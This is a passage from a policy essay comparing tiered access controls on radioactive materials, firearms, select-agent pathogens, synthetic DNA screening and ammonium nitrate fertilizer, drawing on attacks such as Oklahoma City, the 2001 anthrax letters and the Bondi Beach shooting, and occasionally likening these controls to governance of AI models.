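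Campaigners are also fighting a plan to widen the exempt tier. Birkby (2026), in *From the US*, relays a warning from an American anti-nuclear group that the NRC would exempt set amounts of nearly 800 radioactive materials from licensing. Birkby objects that no level of radioactivity is safe. For planning, regulators generally assume that even a small dose slightly raises the risk of cancer, so exempting a material means accepting some risk. The NRC's 2007 review is good evidence that the harm from existing exempt products is acceptable, but it can't show whether the same is true of materials that were not exempt at the time.

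### What makes quantity a usable measure

A threshold based on quantity works only if harm grows with the amount. Radiation injuries meet this condition, so a regulator can leave smoke detectors alone and guard cancer-treatment machines. American rules for toxins also exempt amounts below set limits, and lawmakers have used the computing power spent on training as a rough measure of an AI model's danger. Quantity is an imperfect measure even for radioactive materials, because the cost of a dirty bomb depends heavily on where it goes off and how thoroughly people want the area cleaned.

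The danger from separate sources must also add up predictably. If two small sources together are about as dangerous as one source of their combined size, a regulator can ignore single smoke detectors and worry only about someone who collects an enormous number of them. But someone has to total the amounts, both within a storeroom and across sellers, and no system does this reliably for Category 3 purchases in the United States.

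Finally, inspectors must be able to find and measure the material, which radiation makes unusually easy. In Goiânia, the physicist identified the danger with a borrowed instrument, and survey teams then traced the caesium through houses, streets and a junkyard. Inspectors can compare what they measure with the amount on a licence. A source is also in only one place at a time, so when a hospital sells one, the tracking system can move it from the hospital's record to the buyer's.

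## Licensing the person: firearms

Radiation regulators are mainly concerned with how much material a holder has. Gun laws also classify weapons, but they focus much more on the buyer, because one ordinary rifle is enough for a massacre and millions of people own one without hurting anybody.

### Ordinary guns and machine guns in the United States

Most American guns are in the lowest tier. A customer at a licensed dealer fills in a federal form, and the dealer asks the FBI or a state agency to look for disqualifying records, such as a felony conviction, a domestic violence order or an involuntary stay in a psychiatric hospital. The answer usually comes within minutes, and the FBI refuses about one buyer in a hundred. Federal law doesn't require private sellers to run this check, though many states do.

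After the gang shootings of the Prohibition years, Congress passed the National Firearms Act of 1934, which put machine guns, silencers and short-barrelled rifles and shotguns in a stricter tier. Congress added grenades and other "destructive devices" in 1968. A buyer had to send the government an application with fingerprints, wait for approval and pay a $200 tax. The tax was about the price of a Thompson submachine gun in 1934, or nearly $5,000 in today's money, but Congress never raised it. Approval also registers the weapon to the applicant in a central record, according to a Federal Register notice from the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF), which runs the system.

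The first draft of the National Firearms Act covered pistols and revolvers, but Congress removed them, and handguns are now used in most American gun murders. Guns of all kinds killed more than 46,000 people in the United States in 2023, over half of them by suicide. The strict tier covers the weapons people feared most in 1934, but most gun deaths involve weapons in the less strict tier.

In 1986 Congress froze the civilian stock of machine guns by limiting private ownership to those lawfully registered by 19 May of that year. *ATF Proposes Streamlining Machine Gun Transfer Procedures for Licensees* (2026), a note from the law firm Wiley, describes the special rules under which licensed manufacturers, importers and dealers may still handle newer ones. Civilians can trade roughly 176,000 of the older guns, which often sell for tens of thousands of dollars.

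Owners of registered machine guns have very rarely killed anyone with them. This was already true before the 1986 freeze, so it is probably due more to the registration process, or to the kind of person willing to go through it, than to the freeze. Criminals who want automatic weapons have other sources. Between 2017 and 2021 the ATF recovered more than 5,000 illegal devices that convert ordinary guns to automatic fire, some of them 3D-printed from downloaded files.

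In 2017 a gunman in Las Vegas killed 58 people with ordinary rifles, many fitted with bump stocks, which let a rifle fire almost as fast as a machine gun. The ATF banned bump stocks the next year. The Supreme Court threw out the ban in 2024 because a rifle with a bump stock did not meet the 1934 Act's definition of a machine gun.

### How a tax cut removed a tier

In July 2025 Congress cut the tax to zero, from 1 January 2026, for everything in the strict tier except machine guns and destructive devices. The eCFR, the online edition of federal regulations, still lists $200 for transferring those two. Buyers responded quickly, judging by the title of American Rifleman's *150,000 NFA Applications Filed On Day 1 After $0 Tax Stamp* (2026). They still had to give fingerprints and register.

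That changed because Congress had justified the law as a use of its power to tax, and the Supreme Court had upheld the 1934 Act on that basis in 1937. In August 2026 a federal judge in Texas, James Hendrix, ruled that without the tax, the permit rules for silencers, short-barrelled guns and some other weapons were no longer valid. The ruling protected only the people and groups in the case. OPB's *Part of a key firearms law lapsed following a federal court decision* (2026) relayed advice to see a lawyer before skipping registration.

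The Justice Department did not appeal. On 9 October it stopped enforcing registration of these items, except in about 15 states whose own laws require buyers to go through the federal process, according to ABC News' *Justice Department won't enforce registration rules on silencers and certain guns* (2026). Machine guns and destructive devices must still be registered. Officials said buyers would still have to pass a background check, but that requirement mainly applies to sales by dealers. Private sales of these items now need no check in states that don't require one, as Lickenbrock (2026) points out in *ATF Calls Failure to Enforce NFA “Liberty and Justice For All”*, an article for the gun control group Everytown.

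Congress cut a tax but never voted to end the registration of silencers. A court and an agency then removed most of a regulatory tier that had stood for 92 years.

### Australia asks for a reason

On 28 April 1996 a gunman with semi-automatic rifles killed 35 people at Port Arthur in Tasmania. Twelve days later, Australia's federal, state and territory governments adopted the National Firearms Agreement, which each state then wrote into its own law. The agreement sorted guns into five categories, mainly by how fast they could fire and how easily someone could hide them.

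| Category | Main types of gun | Who could have one |
|---|---|---|
| A | Air rifles, low-powered rifles and shotguns that are not semi-automatic or pump-action | Licence holders with a genuine reason |
| B | More powerful rifles that are not semi-automatic | Licence holders who also showed a need for this type |
| C | Low-powered semi-automatic rifles, semi-automatic and pump-action shotguns, all with small magazines | Mostly farmers who could show that nothing in A or B would do |
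| D | Powerful semi-automatic rifles and guns with larger magazines | Official users and a few professionals |
| H | Handguns | Target shooters, security guards and a few others |

An American can buy a gun unless the government finds a reason to refuse, whereas an Australian must give a reason for having one. Hunting, farm work and target shooting are accepted reasons, but self-defence is not. The applicant must also be a "fit and proper person", take safety training and store the gun securely. Owners had to register every gun, get a separate permit for each new one and wait at least 28 days for it.

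Governments then bought back the guns that people could no longer keep. Owners handed in about 650,000, around a fifth of the estimated national stock, and the government paid for them by temporarily raising a health levy on income.

States later relaxed some of these conditions. By 2025 the waiting period in New South Wales applied only to a first gun, according to The Independent's *Bondi gunman had ‘no incidents’ with his firearms licence*. Australians now legally own about 4 million guns, more than before Port Arthur.

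### The Bondi Beach attack

On 14 December 2025, two gunmen opened fire on about 1,000 people celebrating Hanukkah at Bondi Beach in Sydney. They killed 15 people and wounded 40, according to LSJ's *Royal Commission hands down interim report on Bondi terror attack* (2026). Police shot dead one of the men, Sajid Akram, 50, and charged his 24-year-old son Naveed with 59 offences, including 15 counts of murder. Police allege the two followed an ideology linked to Islamic State.

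The father legally owned six guns, all registered. Two days after the attack, Fay (2025) explained in *Why can someone in suburban Sydney own 6 guns legally?* that he had a recreational hunting licence and belonged to a gun club. Police first said that he had been licensed for ten years, then corrected themselves. According to Townhall's account of the correction, his 2015 application had lapsed because he never had his photograph taken, and he applied again in 2020 and got the licence in 2023.

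Applications normally took six to ten weeks. The state's premier, Chris Minns, blamed the long delay on bureaucracy and said no specific threat had caused it, according to The Independent's *Bureaucratic mishap delayed gun license for accused Bondi Beach shooter*. In 2019 the domestic intelligence agency, ASIO, had investigated Naveed, who lived with his father, over extremist links. When reporters asked why the father could still have guns, Minns said he didn't know.

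Experts who watched video of the attack thought the men were using "straight-pull" guns, which a practised shooter can fire faster than a normal bolt-action rifle. These guns were not semi-automatic, so recreational hunters could have them. The 1996 categories were based on particular mechanisms, so a faster design could still fall into the lower tiers.

New South Wales changed its law within ten days. According to the NSW Government's *Tighter gun laws, reforms to bolster community safety pass NSW Parliament* (2025), the Act allows only farmers and other primary producers to have straight-pull guns, requires every licence holder to join a gun club, and stops applicants from challenging licensing decisions before the state's tribunal. There had been no limit on how many guns a person could own, and one man had 298. Most people may now own up to four, and farmers and sporting shooters up to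 ten.

National Cabinet, made up of the prime minister and the state and territory leaders, met the day after the attack and promised to restrict licences to citizens and check applicants against shared intelligence, including ASIO's (Patrick, 2026, *Gun Shy. Politicians pull shutters on gun control even after Bondi attacks*). A federal Act in January 2026 created the legal basis for those checks and for a new buyback. In April, the Royal Commission on Antisemitism and Social Cohesion (2026), a public inquiry into the attack, urged governments to carry out the buyback and finish updating the 1996 agreement.

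A limit of four guns would still have left the Bondi attackers with two each. The rule on straight-pull guns might have slowed their fire. Restricting licences to citizens would have excluded the father, an Indian citizen with permanent residence, but citizenship is a poor guide to who is dangerous, and his son was an Australian citizen. The intelligence check most directly addresses the apparent failure, provided that licensing officers may consider what an agency knows about other people in an applicant's home.

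The buyback has gone slowly. New South Wales began collecting guns on 2 November and could take in up to 274,000, about a quarter of those registered in the state, according to The Queenslander's *Buyback bookings* (2026). The Australian Capital Territory has also joined, after the federal government agreed to pay 75% of its buyback costs. Queensland, Tasmania and the Northern Territory have refused to join.

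A New South Wales parliamentary inquiry is considering a bill to repeal the new limits. Graham Park, president of the Shooters Union, told it that licensed shooters are among the most vetted people in the state, according to The Queenslander's *‘Something has failed’* (2026). Park also said licensed shooters had nothing to do with the Bondi attack, though one of the gunmen was licensed. Leon Elski, who shielded his eight-year-old daughter with his body during the attack, supported the limits and stronger checks on why people want a licence, but was open to adjusting the details.

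### What happened to deaths after 1996

Australia's gun death rate fell from an average of 3.6 per 100,000 people a year in 1979–1996 to 1.2 in 1997–2013, according to a 2016 study by Simon Chapman, Philip Alpers and Michael Jones in the medical journal JAMA. The rate was already falling by 3% a year before the reforms, and it fell by 4.9% a year after them. The faster fall was statistically significant for suicides but not quite for homicides.

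Suicides and homicides that did not involve guns rose by 2.1% a year before 1996 and fell by 1.4% a year afterward. This is evidence that people did not simply switch to other methods. It also suggests that something besides the gun laws was reducing violence and suicide at the time, and Chapman and colleagues concluded that they could not tell how much of the change the reforms had caused.

The earlier decline had already caused a dispute. In 2007 Jeanine Baker and Samara McPhedran, who both had links to shooting organisations, extended the pre-1996 trend forward and found that gun homicides afterwards were no lower than that trend predicted. Christine Neill and Andrew Leigh replied that this conclusion depended on the method. A straight line that slopes down steeply enough eventually predicts fewer than zero deaths, and the actual number can't fall that low under any law. When they used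 a longer run of data, or a model that could not go below zero, Baker and McPhedran's results no longer held.

In 2010 the economists Leigh and Neill used a better design. People in some states had handed in far more guns per head than people in others, so they tested whether deaths fell most in the states that gave up the most guns. They estimated that the buyback cut gun suicides by almost 80%, with no significant change in other suicides. Their estimate for homicides was similar in size but much less certain. An 80% fall seems very large for removing a fifth of the guns, although the share of households with a gun nearly halved. With only eight states and territories to compare, the exact figure is not very reliable.

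Mass shootings are rarer and harder to analyse. In the 18 years up to Port Arthur, Australia had 13 in which at least five victims died. It then had none for 22 years, until a man killed six members of his family and himself on a farm in 2018. Chapman and colleagues calculated that if the old rate had continued, the chance of such a gap was about 1 in 200,000. But the rate might have fallen anyway. New Zealand, which did not ban semi-automatic rifles in the 1990s, also had no mass shooting on this scale from 1997 until 2019, when a gunman killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch.

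RAND, an American research organisation that reviews the whole field, finds that the best Australian evidence is consistent with a reduction in gun suicides, mass shootings and killings of women, but RAND doesn't rule out other explanations. That seems fair. It is also impossible to separate the effect of licensing from those of the ban and the buyback in the Australian studies, because all three were introduced together.

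### Permits in American states

Some American states require people to get a permit before buying a gun, and studies of these laws come closer to isolating the effect of checking the person. Connecticut has required a permit for handguns since 1995. Applicants must take a safety course and give their fingerprints to the police.

Kara Rudolph and colleagues (2015) compared Connecticut with a "synthetic" version of itself, a weighted mix of other states that closely matched Connecticut's gun homicide rates before the law. They estimated that the law reduced gun homicides by 40% over ten years. But the mix consisted mostly of Rhode Island, so a few unusual years there could account for much of the estimated reduction. When Alexander McCourt and colleagues (2020) extended the comparison to 2017, the estimate dropped to 28%.

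Missouri did the opposite and repealed its permit law in 2007. McCourt and colleagues estimated that gun homicides were then 47% higher, and gun suicides 24% higher, than they would otherwise have been. Missouri also widened the right to use deadly force in self-defence that year, which may have contributed. The same study found no consistent change in Maryland and Pennsylvania, which had extended background checks to private handgun sales but did not require a permit. Perhaps having to visit the police discourages people from buying guns for others, while a quick check at a counter does not.

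RAND's 2024 review, *The Science of Gun Policy*, is more cautious about permits. It gives its highest grade of evidence to only a few findings, none of them about permit laws. One is that laws against leaving guns within children's reach reduce young people's deaths. The review grades the evidence that dealer checks reduce gun homicides as moderate. The grades depend partly on the number of good studies, and few states have changed their permit laws in recent decades. Permits probably do save lives, but the estimates of 28% and 47% could easily be far off.

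### People change, and records have gaps

A licence holder can become dangerous after passing the check. Canberra Daily's *Gun laws in crosshairs as cops defend Bondi shooting response* reports that, the day after the Bondi shooting, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese gave this as the reason for periodic reviews, saying that "licences should not be in perpetuity". It isn't publicly established when Sajid Akram turned to extremism. If it was after 2023, even a perfect check on his application would have found no sign of it.

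Reviews every few years help only with slow changes. The royal commission heard that people can now radicalise themselves very quickly, and the Hawkesbury Gazette's *Gun clubs urged to become an early warning line against radicalisation* (2026) describes a proposal for gun clubs to watch for signs of it. Regular contact could reveal a change sooner than a form would, but Akram already belonged to a club. When somebody loses a licence, authorities also have to collect their guns, while the provider of a hosted AI model can end a user's access remotely.

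A check also depends on what somebody has recorded and passed on. In 2017 a former airman killed more than two dozen people at a church in Sutherland Springs, Texas, with a rifle he had bought from a dealer. A military court had convicted him of domestic violence, which barred him from buying it, but the Air Force had never reported the conviction to the FBI. In 2015 a man was able to buy the pistol he used to murder nine people at a church in Charleston because the FBI had not finished his check within three business days, after which federal law lets a dealer complete the sale.

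Governments can fix gaps like these, but many killers have no disqualifying record. In a Justice Department-funded database of American mass public shootings from 1966 to 2019, 77% of the attackers had bought at least some of their guns legally.

Screening people on more than formal records, for example on intelligence reports or behaviour, would catch some of these people but wrongly flag many others. Roughly 260,000 people in New South Wales, about one in 33, have a gun licence. If the screening wrongly flagged 1% of the harmless licence holders, police would have to investigate about 2,600 innocent people, perhaps to find one attacker, who might not be among those flagged.

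## Registering laboratories and screening orders: pathogens

In the United States, fewer than 9,000 people are approved to work with the germs and toxins the country considers most dangerous, so regulators can vet each of them far more thoroughly than police in New South Wales could vet the state's 260,000 licensed gun owners.

American law calls these germs and toxins select agents. The list includes the bacteria that cause anthrax and plague, the smallpox and Ebola viruses, toxins such as ricin, and some pathogens of livestock and crops. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the Department of Agriculture's inspection service jointly run the Federal Select Agent Program. A laboratory must register with the programme before it possesses, uses or transfers anything on the list, which excludes most microbes.

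### From a mail order to a register

In May 1995, Larry Wayne Harris of Ohio ordered three vials of plague bacteria from a supplier of laboratory cultures. Harris had microbiology training and ties to the white supremacist group Aryan Nations. No law prohibited anyone from acquiring plague, as Morse (2015) recounts in *Pathogen Security-Help or Hindrance?*. Harris made up a laboratory to meet the supplier's requirement that buyers have an established one. When he called to complain about slow delivery, what he said about his plans worried the staff, who told the CDC. Police found the vials unopened in his car, and he pleaded guilty to wire fraud.

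Congress responded in 1996 by ordering the Department of Health and Human Services, which oversees the CDC, to list dangerous agents and regulate their transfer. From April 1997, laboratories had to register if they shipped or received a listed agent, but not if they only kept one they already had.

In autumn 2001, someone posted letters containing anthrax spores to news organisations and two senators. Twenty-two people developed anthrax and five died. The FBI asked the CDC which laboratories had the strain in the letters, but the CDC's list was probably incomplete because it covered only laboratories that had transferred the strain since 1997.

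Laws passed in 2001 and 2002 extended registration to everyone who possessed a select agent. They also barred some people from access, including those convicted of serious crimes, users of illegal drugs and anyone who had been committed to a mental institution. To get access, staff must give fingerprints and pass an FBI check called a security risk assessment, and their employer must decide that they have a legitimate need. Holding any biological agent without a peaceful purpose now carries up to ten years in prison.

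### The insider problem and Tier 1

The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist at an Army laboratory in Maryland, had sent the letters. Ivins died by suicide in 2008 while prosecutors were preparing charges, so the case never went to trial. A National Academy of Sciences panel reported in 2011 that the scientific evidence was consistent with the FBI's account but could not by itself establish where the spores came from.

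If the FBI was right about Ivins, a register of laboratories and a check of criminal records would not have stopped the attack. He had worked lawfully with anthrax for about twenty years and seems to have had nothing on record that would have barred him under the new laws. A panel of behavioural experts later found that his medical history contained information that should have disqualified him, but nobody had followed it up.

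The government created its strictest tier partly with this case in mind. In 2010, President Obama ordered the agencies to identify the agents with the greatest risk of deliberate misuse, and a federal panel chose 13 for the new Tier 1. Laboratories that hold them must assess each person's suitability before granting access and keep assessing it. They must also train staff every year to recognise and report suspicious behaviour, put three physical barriers around the material and install an intrusion alarm.

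Tier 1 was also meant to help researchers. A 2005 rule had applied the same controls to every select agent, and a federal advisory board objected that this hampered legitimate work on the less dangerous ones.

Australian gun licensing had trouble with people who became dangerous after passing a check. Such changes are easier to notice and act on in a laboratory, where colleagues see each other most days and a manager can cancel a key card in minutes. But colleagues may be reluctant to report a friend, and a scientist who fears losing access may avoid asking for psychiatric help.

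### The programme in numbers

The Federal Select Agent Program had 230 registered organisations in 2024, just over half of them registered for Tier 1 agents. It had 8,902 active security risk assessments and denied access to 18 people. More than 13,000 people had approval at the end of 2012, according to Morse, so the number has fallen by about a third.

Inspectors made 196 visits in 2024. Laboratories reported no thefts and nine losses, of which one was later found and the other eight were record-keeping errors. They also reported 273 releases, such as possible staff exposures, and none led to illness or spread outside the laboratory. The programme referred 14 security matters to the FBI.

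The earlier record is similar. Laboratories reported no thefts between 2004 and 2010. The one confirmed loss in 3,412 transfers was a package that the FBI believes a shipping company destroyed.

This is a good safety record. We can learn less from it about terrorism, because biological attacks were also very rare before 1996. The largest in American history, in Oregon in 1984, made 751 people ill with salmonella, a common bacterium that still isn't a select agent.

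### What the rules cost researchers

In 2010, Beatrice Dias, Elizabeth Casman and colleagues tried to measure how much the laws of 2001 and 2002 had hindered legitimate science. They counted research papers on anthrax and Ebola, excluding those the rules would not affect, such as review articles, and compared the totals with federal research funding. They did the same for *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a common cause of hospital infections that isn't a select agent.

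| Organism | Papers per $1 million before 2002 | Papers per $1 million after 2002 | Increase in cost per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax | 17 | 3 | 5.7 times |
| Ebola | 14 | 6 | 2.3 times |
| *Klebsiella* (unregulated) | 26 | 17 | 1.5 times |

The study estimated that the cost of select agent research rose twofold to fivefold. But *Klebsiella* papers also became more expensive, for reasons unrelated to these laws. Dividing by that increase leaves a rise of about 3.7-fold for anthrax and 1.5-fold for Ebola.

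Even these lower figures probably overstate the effect of the rules. Morse points out that the study did not account for changes in the kind of research, such as a shift toward very expensive animal experiments in high-containment laboratories. Federal money for anthrax also surged after the letters, and a field that gets far more money may well publish less per dollar for a while, whatever the rules.

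After the laws passed, the total number of papers rose, new scientists joined the field and more institutions took part, although many of the newcomers soon left. Collaboration with foreign scientists increased in Ebola research but decreased in some anthrax research.

Grant reports in *Biosecurity laws hobble research* that scientists told Casman their work took twice as long because of paperwork, and that research money was going to guards and cameras. Lisa Hensley, an Army virologist, got clearance for the highest-security laboratory in about a month in 1998, but by 2010 a newcomer needed six to nine months. Her team had also spent nine months trying to get a sample from a laboratory in Germany of the virus that had killed an American soldier.

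Few of the researchers wanted to abolish the rules. In a later survey that Morse cites, 93.4% said that the government should regulate these agents. Respondents rated the FBI's risk assessment as the most effective part of the rules and were much less positive about the paperwork.

### Why quantity rules fit living things badly

Casman's main example of absurd paperwork was that researchers had to record precise volumes even when moving a sample between containers in the same laboratory. Volumes would be worth recording for caesium, but bacteria multiply, so a small sample can become a large one and a stock count can't reliably show whether anyone has taken some. No amount of a live select agent is small enough to ignore, and the programme sets no exempt quantity.

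The programme can use thresholds for toxins because they do not multiply. The Federal Select Agent Program's *Permissible Toxin Amounts* limits how much of each toxin one investigator may hold while remaining exempt from the rules. The limit for abrin, a plant poison, is a thousand times the limit for botulinum toxin. An investigator's holdings count together, as radioactive sources in a storeroom do. Anyone who transfers an exempt amount must document that the recipient has a legitimate need for it.

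Exemptions for live agents depend on how harmful the organism currently is. A laboratory can ask the programme to exclude a weakened strain that poses no severe threat, including strains used to make vaccines. The exclusion ends if someone restores or increases the strain's virulence, according to the Federal Select Agent Program's *FAQ*. A similar rule for AI would return a model to a restricted tier if a user retrained it to recover a dangerous ability. However, a regulator can inspect 230 laboratories much more easily than everyone who has downloaded the model.

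The agencies review the list at least every two years. In January 2025 they removed five agents, including three species of *Brucella*, according to the Federal Select Agent Program's *Changes to the Select Agent and Toxin List*. *Brucella* causes a disease that people usually catch from livestock or unpasteurised milk, and the three species had been among the agents laboratories most often registered to hold.

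Many select agents also occur in nature. The microbiologists Arturo Casadevall and David Relman argue that locking up laboratory stocks therefore gives limited protection against someone with microbiological training, and may create a false sense of security. They think the rules do the most good for agents that no longer circulate, such as smallpox.

Securing stored samples doesn't fully control access to a virus, even an extinct one, because scientists can rebuild some viruses from their genetic sequences. A team in New York did this with poliovirus in 2002, using a published sequence and DNA bought by mail order. Governments therefore turned to the companies that make DNA.

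### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

A biologist who needs a piece of DNA usually sends the sequence to a company, which makes the molecule and mails it. Most orders are harmless. To screen an order, the company uses software to compare the sequence with those of dangerous pathogens and toxins, and checks that the customer is a real person or institution with a plausible use for it. If the software finds a match, staff usually ask questions before deciding whether to fill the order, because vaccine researchers also need such sequences.

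The US government issued voluntary screening guidance in 2010 and updated it in 2023. A 2024 framework then required federally funded researchers to buy only from companies that screened orders. On 5 May 2025, President Trump ordered his science office to revise or replace the framework. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026) noted that this left the future of screening uncertain. The White House published the replacement on 5 November 2026, 15 months late, and it takes full effect in October 2027.

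NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes a policy that requires anyone who receives federal life sciences funding to buy synthetic DNA and RNA from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must screen every order of at least 50 nucleotides (the "letters" of DNA), verify customers, report flagged orders to the authorities and keep records for at least eight years. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose funding and be barred from federal grants for up to five years, and one violation can count against the whole institution.

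The policy also covers benchtop synthesisers, machines that make DNA in the buyer's own laboratory. A new machine must not run a job unless an approved screening system has authorised it, except for limited offline use under set conditions. The provider of a hosted AI model has similar control over its use.

Under the 2024 framework, suppliers mostly vouched for their own compliance. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will now verify screening systems and test suppliers, and the health department will publish a list of compliant suppliers, according to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*.

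An independent test reported in 2024 suggests why this was needed. With FBI approval, Rey Edison, Shay Toner and Kevin Esvelt of MIT ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 providers, and 36 sent them. The fragments were harmless by themselves and legal to sell, but screening should have led more of the companies to ask questions.

In October 2025, a Microsoft team reported in *Science* that screening software often missed altered versions of known toxins designed with AI tools. After its makers improved it, the software caught about 97% of the versions the team thought most likely to work. The team worked only on computers and never made the toxins.

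The main gap in the new policy is that private companies, individuals and laboratories without federal money can still buy from suppliers that don't screen. NTI wants Congress to combine two pending bills, S. 3741 and H.R. 10197, into a law that covers every supplier selling to American or foreign customers. Major American DNA companies support a law for the whole US market, perhaps because those that screen now compete with firms that save money by not screening.

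Several scientists described other gaps, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of a report in *Science*. Esvelt welcomed the policy but thought that some of its key wording was vague and that the length threshold left room for misuse. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University noted that the policy doesn't cover benchtop machines already in use, and that scientists can modify DNA without synthesising it from scratch. Drew Endy of Stanford University called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but wasn't sure that NIST would get the money to do its part.

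Britain published voluntary screening guidance in October 2024. The European Commission proposed compulsory screening in December 2025 as part of a Biotech Act, which the European Parliament and the member states must still approve. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) suggests that American rules may spread without a treaty, because foreign companies will want to keep selling to American laboratories. That seems plausible for large exporters but not for small firms with only local customers.

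### Physical checks and AI models

In June 2026, the heads of the major AI companies joined AI sceptics, biologists and national security experts in calling for mandatory screening, as reported in GEN's *open letter in support of mandatory nucleic acid synthesis screening and recordkeeping* (2026). They agree on little else about AI policy, but all can support a rule that does not depend on how AI models are released.

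Someone who gets dangerous advice from an AI model still needs biological material and equipment to act on it. A DNA company can refuse a suspicious order whether the customer consulted a hosted model, an open-weight model or a textbook. Screening therefore still works if a model's weights leak, unlike an AI company's vetting of users who want advanced biology features. It also leaves the model available for other uses. Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, call synthetic DNA and RNA "an outstanding biotech governance chokepoint" for similar reasons.

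Controls on DNA synthesis can't block every route to a dangerous pathogen. Some suppliers don't screen, older benchtop machines have no built-in checks, and some pathogens exist in nature. Monrad and colleagues, who write for the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio, want more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers by 2030, and 90% to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. Even if the industry met both targets, some suppliers would fill a dangerous order.

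US federal agencies sold used laboratory equipment that officials had flagged as high-risk for export, according to *US government sold off old lab equipment despite biosecurity risk* (Cathell, 2026), a news report on a GAO audit.

Screening that stops most attempts is still worth having, particularly if it adds little burden for legitimate customers. The people it stops are likely to be less skilled, and they would also gain the most from an AI model's help. The case for relying on screening instead of restricting models is weaker. A government can tighten the rules for DNA suppliers later, but nobody can recall an open-weight model, so the physical checks would need to be effective before a developer released a model with dangerous biological skills. In the United States, these checks will not be fully in force until October 2027, and then only for buyers with federal money. They also don't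 prevent hacking, which needs no laboratory supplies.

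## Fertilizer and explosives precursors in the United States after Oklahoma City

On 19 April 1995 Timothy McVeigh, an Army veteran who saw the federal government as an enemy, detonated a bomb in a rented truck in front of the Alfred P. Murrah Federal Building in Oklahoma City, killing 168 people, 19 of them children. The bomb's main ingredient was ammonium nitrate fertilizer. McVeigh's accomplice, Terry Nichols, had bought fertilizer from a farm co-operative in Kansas under the name "Mike Havens". No federal law required the co-operative to check his identity. The FBI found the co-operative's receipt at Nichols's home, with McVeigh's fingerprints on it.

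Federal law already required dynamite dealers and many of their customers to have licenses. The bombing exposed a gap in controls on the sale of explosives' ingredients. Britain's 1883 Act had treated such ingredients as explosives when someone held them in suspicious circumstances.

### Studies, dealer awareness and a law

Congress began by ordering a study in 1996 of whether manufacturers could mark explosives or make their ingredients inert, and whether buyers should need licences. The National Academies, which advise the government on science, published the results in 1998. *Reducing the Threat of Improvised Explosive Device Attacks* (2018), a later National Academies report, summarises the advice. The 1998 panel ranked the chemicals of most concern and suggested tying controls to the level of threat. The government could start by making dealers more alert and, if bombings increased,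 move on to sales records and licences, and then to altering or banning the chemicals. The panel also wanted the costs worked out before the government imposed any of these controls.

For years the federal government stayed at the bottom of that ladder. ATF, the federal agency for firearms and explosives, worked with the fertilizer industry on campaigns such as "Be Aware for America", which began in 1995 and encouraged dealers to report suspicious customers. The FBI later approached sellers of other precursors, including pool and beauty suppliers, and found that it had to keep going back because staff changed so often. This is cheap and can work, as the Birmingham wholesaler's employee showed in 1883. But it depends on shop assistants noticing something odd, and a stranger buying fertilizer in farm country doesn't stand out much.

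The Safe Explosives Act of 2002 extended the federal permit requirement to buyers who stayed within one state. It covered dynamite, TNT and some ready-made blends containing ammonium nitrate, but not the raw chemical, as the Los Angeles Times' *Fertilizer law seen as weak on security* (2007) pointed out. The Act therefore tightened access to a tier of materials that McVeigh and Nichols had largely avoided in the Oklahoma City bombing seven years earlier.

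Congress finally addressed ammonium nitrate fertilizer in December 2007, in a few pages of a large spending bill. The law required the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) to register buyers and sellers of ammonium nitrate, but let the department decide which products to cover. An earlier version, passed by the House in October, set a threshold of 33% nitrogen and allowed the department to lower it. Negotiators removed the threshold at the last minute.

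The number mattered because the two sides disagreed about which grades were dangerous. ATF and defence officials wanted to include weaker blends, citing partly classified military tests. The Fertilizer Institute, a trade group, replied that there was no public evidence for this and that ATF had refused to share its data. Anonymous officials told the Los Angeles Times that the institute's staff had seen videos of the tests. Unlike radiation regulators, who can publish the calculations behind their thresholds, the government could not fully explain where the line should go without revealing information that might help a bomber. This made it harder to persuade the people who would have to obey the rule.

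The fertilizer industry supported the 2007 law, but many security specialists thought it was too weak. Bill Albright, a former ATF official, said it gave no guarantee of public security. The International Society of Explosives Engineers wanted ATF to run the scheme because ATF already licensed explosives and a second agency would cause confusion.

### The rule that stalled

DHS asked for comments in 2008 and published a proposed rule in August 2011. CISA, the DHS agency now responsible for the rule, describes the plan in *Ammonium Nitrate Security Program*. Every buyer and seller would apply for a registration number, and the government would check each applicant against its terrorist watchlist. At each sale, the buyer would show the number and photo identification, or act as the named agent of someone who had registered. Sellers would keep records for two years and report thefts and losses.

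This would have been a fairly light form of licensing. Applicants would not have had to prove that they farmed, and the watchlist check would have caught only people the government already suspected. The proposal would still have made a purchase like Nichols's harder, because a buyer using a made-up name would have needed identification to match.

The department held public meetings that autumn and took comments until December, then published no final rule. By 2016 it was struggling to find a cost-effective way to regulate, which was one reason it asked the National Academies for a new study, according to the specialist blog Chemical Facility Security News (2016). Americans used about 8 billion pounds (3.6 million tonnes) of ammonium nitrate a year when the law passed, roughly half of it in farming and half in commercial explosives. The rule would therefore have required checks on a very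 large number of ordinary sales to find perhaps one dangerous buyer in many years.

Farmers would have borne much of the inconvenience, since they need fertilizer at particular times of year and may depend on one local dealer. Bennie Thompson, the Mississippi congressman who sponsored the law, had promised to keep ammonium nitrate "continually available for agriculture use". Dealers can also avoid the paperwork by no longer selling it, which seems to have happened in New York. A state official told the National Academies that the number of outlets carrying ammonium nitrate fell after the state began to regulate it.

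Explosives makers had a different reason to protect the supply of ammonium nitrate. It had largely replaced nitroglycerine products, and IME, the explosives makers' trade association, considers the change a significant safety improvement. A rule that made ammonium nitrate scarce could have pushed blasters back toward explosives that are more dangerous to handle.

While the federal rule was pending, some states introduced their own controls on ammonium nitrate. The National Academies counted fifteen. Most required shops to record the date, quantity and buyer's identity. Eleven required sellers to hold a licence, but none required buyers to have one. About half required shops to secure their stock and allowed them to refuse suspicious customers. Each of these states bordered at least one state without controls, and farmers in New York could legally buy from distributors outside the state.

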